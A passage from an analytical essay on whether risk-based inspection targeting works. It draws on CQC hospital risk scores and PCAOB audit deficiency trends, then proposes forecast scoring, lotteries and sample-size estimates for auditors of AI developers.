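|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (bands 1 to 3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Lower risk (bands 4 to 6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

The score was right for 49 of the 103 inspections, or 47.6%. Predicting a poor rating every time would have been right for 82.

The score did somewhat better at picking out the very worst trusts. Inspectors rated 6 of the 27 trusts in the highest risk band inadequate (22%), against 7 of the other 76 (9%). Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the score can't be used to set priorities, and missing seven of the 13 inadequate trusts is a failure for a regulator that wants to find them all. But 13 cases are few, and the score might still help decide which trusts to visit first, because the rate of inadequate ratings was more than twice as high in the top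 band as in the others. The score seems too weak to justify leaving any trust out.

The results don't show why the score did badly. Weighting all the indicators equally may have masked the useful ones, or figures for a whole trust may have hidden one bad department. The inspectors' ratings may also have been unreliable. CQC may have brought some inspections forward because of information outside the score, which could have biased the comparison in either direction.

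Accuracy is a poor measure for rare, serious failures. When only the highest band counted as high risk, the score correctly classified 72.8% of trusts as inadequate or not inadequate. Labelling every trust "not inadequate" would have been right 87% of the time but would have found none of the inadequate ones. An AI auditor should instead count how many of the serious deficiencies were in units the plan had ranked low. Griffiths and colleagues could check this for trusts only because CQC had committed to inspecting every one, whatever its score.

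### What a falling deficiency rate means

Most inspectorates have no lottery or full round of inspections to learn from, so they look at trends. The PCAOB's results for the largest American audit firms show how hard a trend can be to interpret, even with hundreds of inspections. The figures below give the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*).

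| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The latest drop in deficient audits is very unlikely to be due to chance. In 2025, inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four and found 20 of the 256 deficient, down from 50 of 255 the year before. CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000.

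The firms prefer to explain the fall in deficiency rates by better auditing. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. At least some of the fall also came before most of the present board arrived in February 2026. When the PCAOB announced the improved 2024 results, it pointed to its own efforts, including more guidance and regular meetings with firms. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reported that George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said during the 2025 inspections that he was certain rates would fall again.

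The size of the fall is harder to explain. According to calculations on CLS Blue Sky Blog, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14% and 17% if earlier trends had continued, which leaves six to nine percentage points of the fall unexplained. EY's investment can't explain why the other five firms improved in the same year. The same six networks did not improve worldwide. Regulators in 52 jurisdictions, including the United States, reported problems in 35% of the networks' audits they inspected, up from 34% a year earlier and 26% in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. Those regulators have different standards, so the contrast is only suggestive.

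Because inspectors choose most audits for their risk, a change in selection could lower the deficiency rate without any change in auditing, but it would have to be drastic. Suppose 24% of audits chosen for risk are deficient, compared with 8% of the others. If three quarters of the sample is chosen for risk, the overall rate is 20%. Inspectors would have to stop choosing by risk altogether to bring it down to 8%. They could also have kept the same proportions but become worse at recognising risky audits, which outsiders would find difficult to detect.

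Inspection practice may have changed too. The Securities and Exchange Commission has cut the PCAOB's budget and staff and replaced most of its board. CLS Blue Sky Blog also notes that all four reports on the 2024 inspections carry the same date, while the dates of those on the 2025 inspections range from 21 May to 22 July. The spread is consistent with the board considering objections from some firms. An appeal to the SEC seems less likely, because the PCAOB would normally have posted a redacted report during the appeal, and it posted none. The dates are weak evidence, though, and an ordinary technical dispute could have caused some of the delay.

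Here is the evidence that could separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Firms audit better | The rate falls as much among randomly selected audits, and inspectors who re-examine old files without seeing the earlier findings still reach the old rate |
| Selection changed | The rate among randomly selected audits stays the same while the overall rate falls |
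| Inspectors look less hard | They spend fewer hours per audit, and find fewer deficiencies when they re-examine old files |
| Officials removed findings | Draft reports contain more deficiencies than final ones |

The PCAOB could publish most of this without naming any firm's clients. Even then, one year of random selections might not be enough to show whether targeting works. Random selections make up about a fifth of 255 audits, or roughly 50, and a fall from ten deficient audits in 50 to four in 50 gives a p-value of about 0.15.

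Later harm is even less useful as a check, since only one of the 312 audits that inspectors reviewed at the six firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts, according to the Center for Audit Quality. The centre treats this year's decline as evidence of meaningful progress, despite its own warning, mentioned earlier, about comparing years. The warning is sounder. Comparisons between years will be even less reliable once the PCAOB moves to inspecting quality control systems, unless inspectors use the old and new methods side by side for a year.

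The most likely explanation for the fall in the Big Four's deficiency rate is some real improvement plus something else. Whatever the mix, the fall is weak evidence about whether the PCAOB's targeting works. If inspectors choose audits for risk, the deficiency rate falls when firms improve or when inspectors get worse at picking risky audits.

### A test an AI auditor could run

An auditor can avoid some of this ambiguity by writing down predictions before fieldwork starts. For each unit, the auditor would record the failure rate it expects in that year's random tests and give a sealed copy to a regulator or the developer's board committee. The developer's staff shouldn't see the predictions in advance, or they might focus their preparation on the units with the worst forecasts. The auditor should compare the predictions only with the random test results, because it picks the other tests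 partly for their chance of failing.

Such forecasts are usually graded by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, with a failure counted as 1 and a pass as 0. Lower scores are better. The running example gives each access control test a 35% chance of failing, so a failed test scores 0.65², or 0.42, and a pass scores 0.35², or 0.12. The auditor's score should be compared with that of a forecaster who knows nothing about the units and predicts 20% for all of them. If three of eight random tests in access control fail, the auditor does better, scoring 0.235 against 0.265. If only one fails, the auditor does worse, scoring 0.160 against 0.115. If a plan's forecasts keep scoring worse than a flat 20%, they don't justify moving audit days between units.

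The auditor can also compare the deficiencies found per day of work in the targeted and random shares, weighted by severity. For example, a critical deficiency could count as ten points, a medium one as three and a minor one as one.

| | Targeted share | Random share |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor-days | 240 | 60 |
| Critical, medium and minor deficiencies | 1, 8, 12 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Points | 46 | 9 |
| Points per day | 0.19 | 0.15 |

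In this invented year, targeting looks slightly better. A single critical deficiency in the random share would have raised its yield to 0.32 and reversed the result, so one year is too little to draw conclusions from. Points should be given only for causes that are new to the register, or an auditor could raise the targeted score by finding the same faulty template again. Days spent checking repairs should be counted separately, because a check that confirms a repair finds no deficiency but may still prevent a theft.

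Serious incidents offer a check that doesn't depend on where the auditor looked. The auditor would trace each one to the control that should have stopped it and note how the plan had ranked that unit. An incident in a low-ranked unit is a miss, like the seven inadequate hospitals outside CQC's top band. If targeting works, high-ranked units will have fewer incidents, so misses will make up a larger share of the total. The auditor should therefore track the number of misses as well as their share.

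None of these measures shows that an examination prevented anything. Auditors could test this with a lottery like OSHA's. Suppose capability testing and release decisions have similar weights at six developers, and auditors have time to examine only one of the two in depth at each developer. A lottery could assign three developers to an in-depth examination of capability testing and the other three to one of release decisions. A year later, random tests would show whether the examined units fail less often than the same units at the other three developers. Choosing at random between two units within one company would be simpler, but managers might move engineers from the unexamined unit to the examined one, which would make the examination look more effective than it was. Units with a known critical deficiency should be left out of the lottery, because auditors should not postpone examining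 them for an experiment.

### How many audit cycles this would take

Suppose the units that a plan ranks highest really fail 30% of random tests and the lowest-ranked fail 15%. An auditor needs about 7.85 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.15², or 118, tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because tests within a unit tend to fail together, the auditor will usually need more. With eight tests per unit and a modest correlation of 0.2, each group needs 2.4 times as many tests, or 283.

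The plan in the running example has eight random tests in each of five units. Comparing the top two units with the bottom two gives 16 tests per group each year at one developer, or 96 at six. The table applies the same method to the lottery, which would have 48 tests per group across six developers. For incidents, the table assumes one serious incident per developer per year. If the ranking were worthless, 40% of these incidents would fall in the top two units.

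| Question | Difference to detect | Evidence needed | Cycles with one developer | Cycles with six developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do high-ranked units fail more random tests? | 30% against 15% | 283 tests per group | 18 | 3 |
| Do serious incidents occur in high-ranked units? | 60% instead of 40% | 47 incidents | 47 | 8 |
| Does a deep examination halve later failures? | 25% to 12.5% | 358 tests per group | 45 | 8 |
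| Does it cut them by 9%, as at OSHA? | 25% to 22.75% | About 13,500 tests per group | About 1,700 | About 280 |

So six developers would need about three annual cycles to show that a plan ranks units sensibly, and about eight to show that deep examinations prevent failures, if the effect is very large. They would never detect an effect as small as the one Johnson and colleagues found. These figures are optimistic, because auditors would return to the same units each year and learn less each time. If Illinois auditors recorded predictions starting with their first audits in 2028, the earliest answer about ranking would come at the end of 2030, after about ten more major releases.

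Doubling the tests per unit to 16 would require another 60 auditor-days per developer but cut the time needed only from 2.9 cycles to 2.5, because tests in the same unit overlap so much. Adding developers helps more. With ten, answering the ranking question would take two cycles.

Results can be pooled only if auditors use the same categories, severity grades and rules for drawing random tests, and if one body holds the results. The two Illinois offices that receive every audit report could pool them if state guidance required auditors to mark their random tests and attach their predictions. With the same data, the offices could apply other targeting rules retrospectively, as Johnson and colleagues did, and see whether last year's failure rate, a longer average or plain rotation would have ranked the units better. They should choose which rules to compare before looking at the results, because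 with so few developers, at least one rule is likely to look good by chance.
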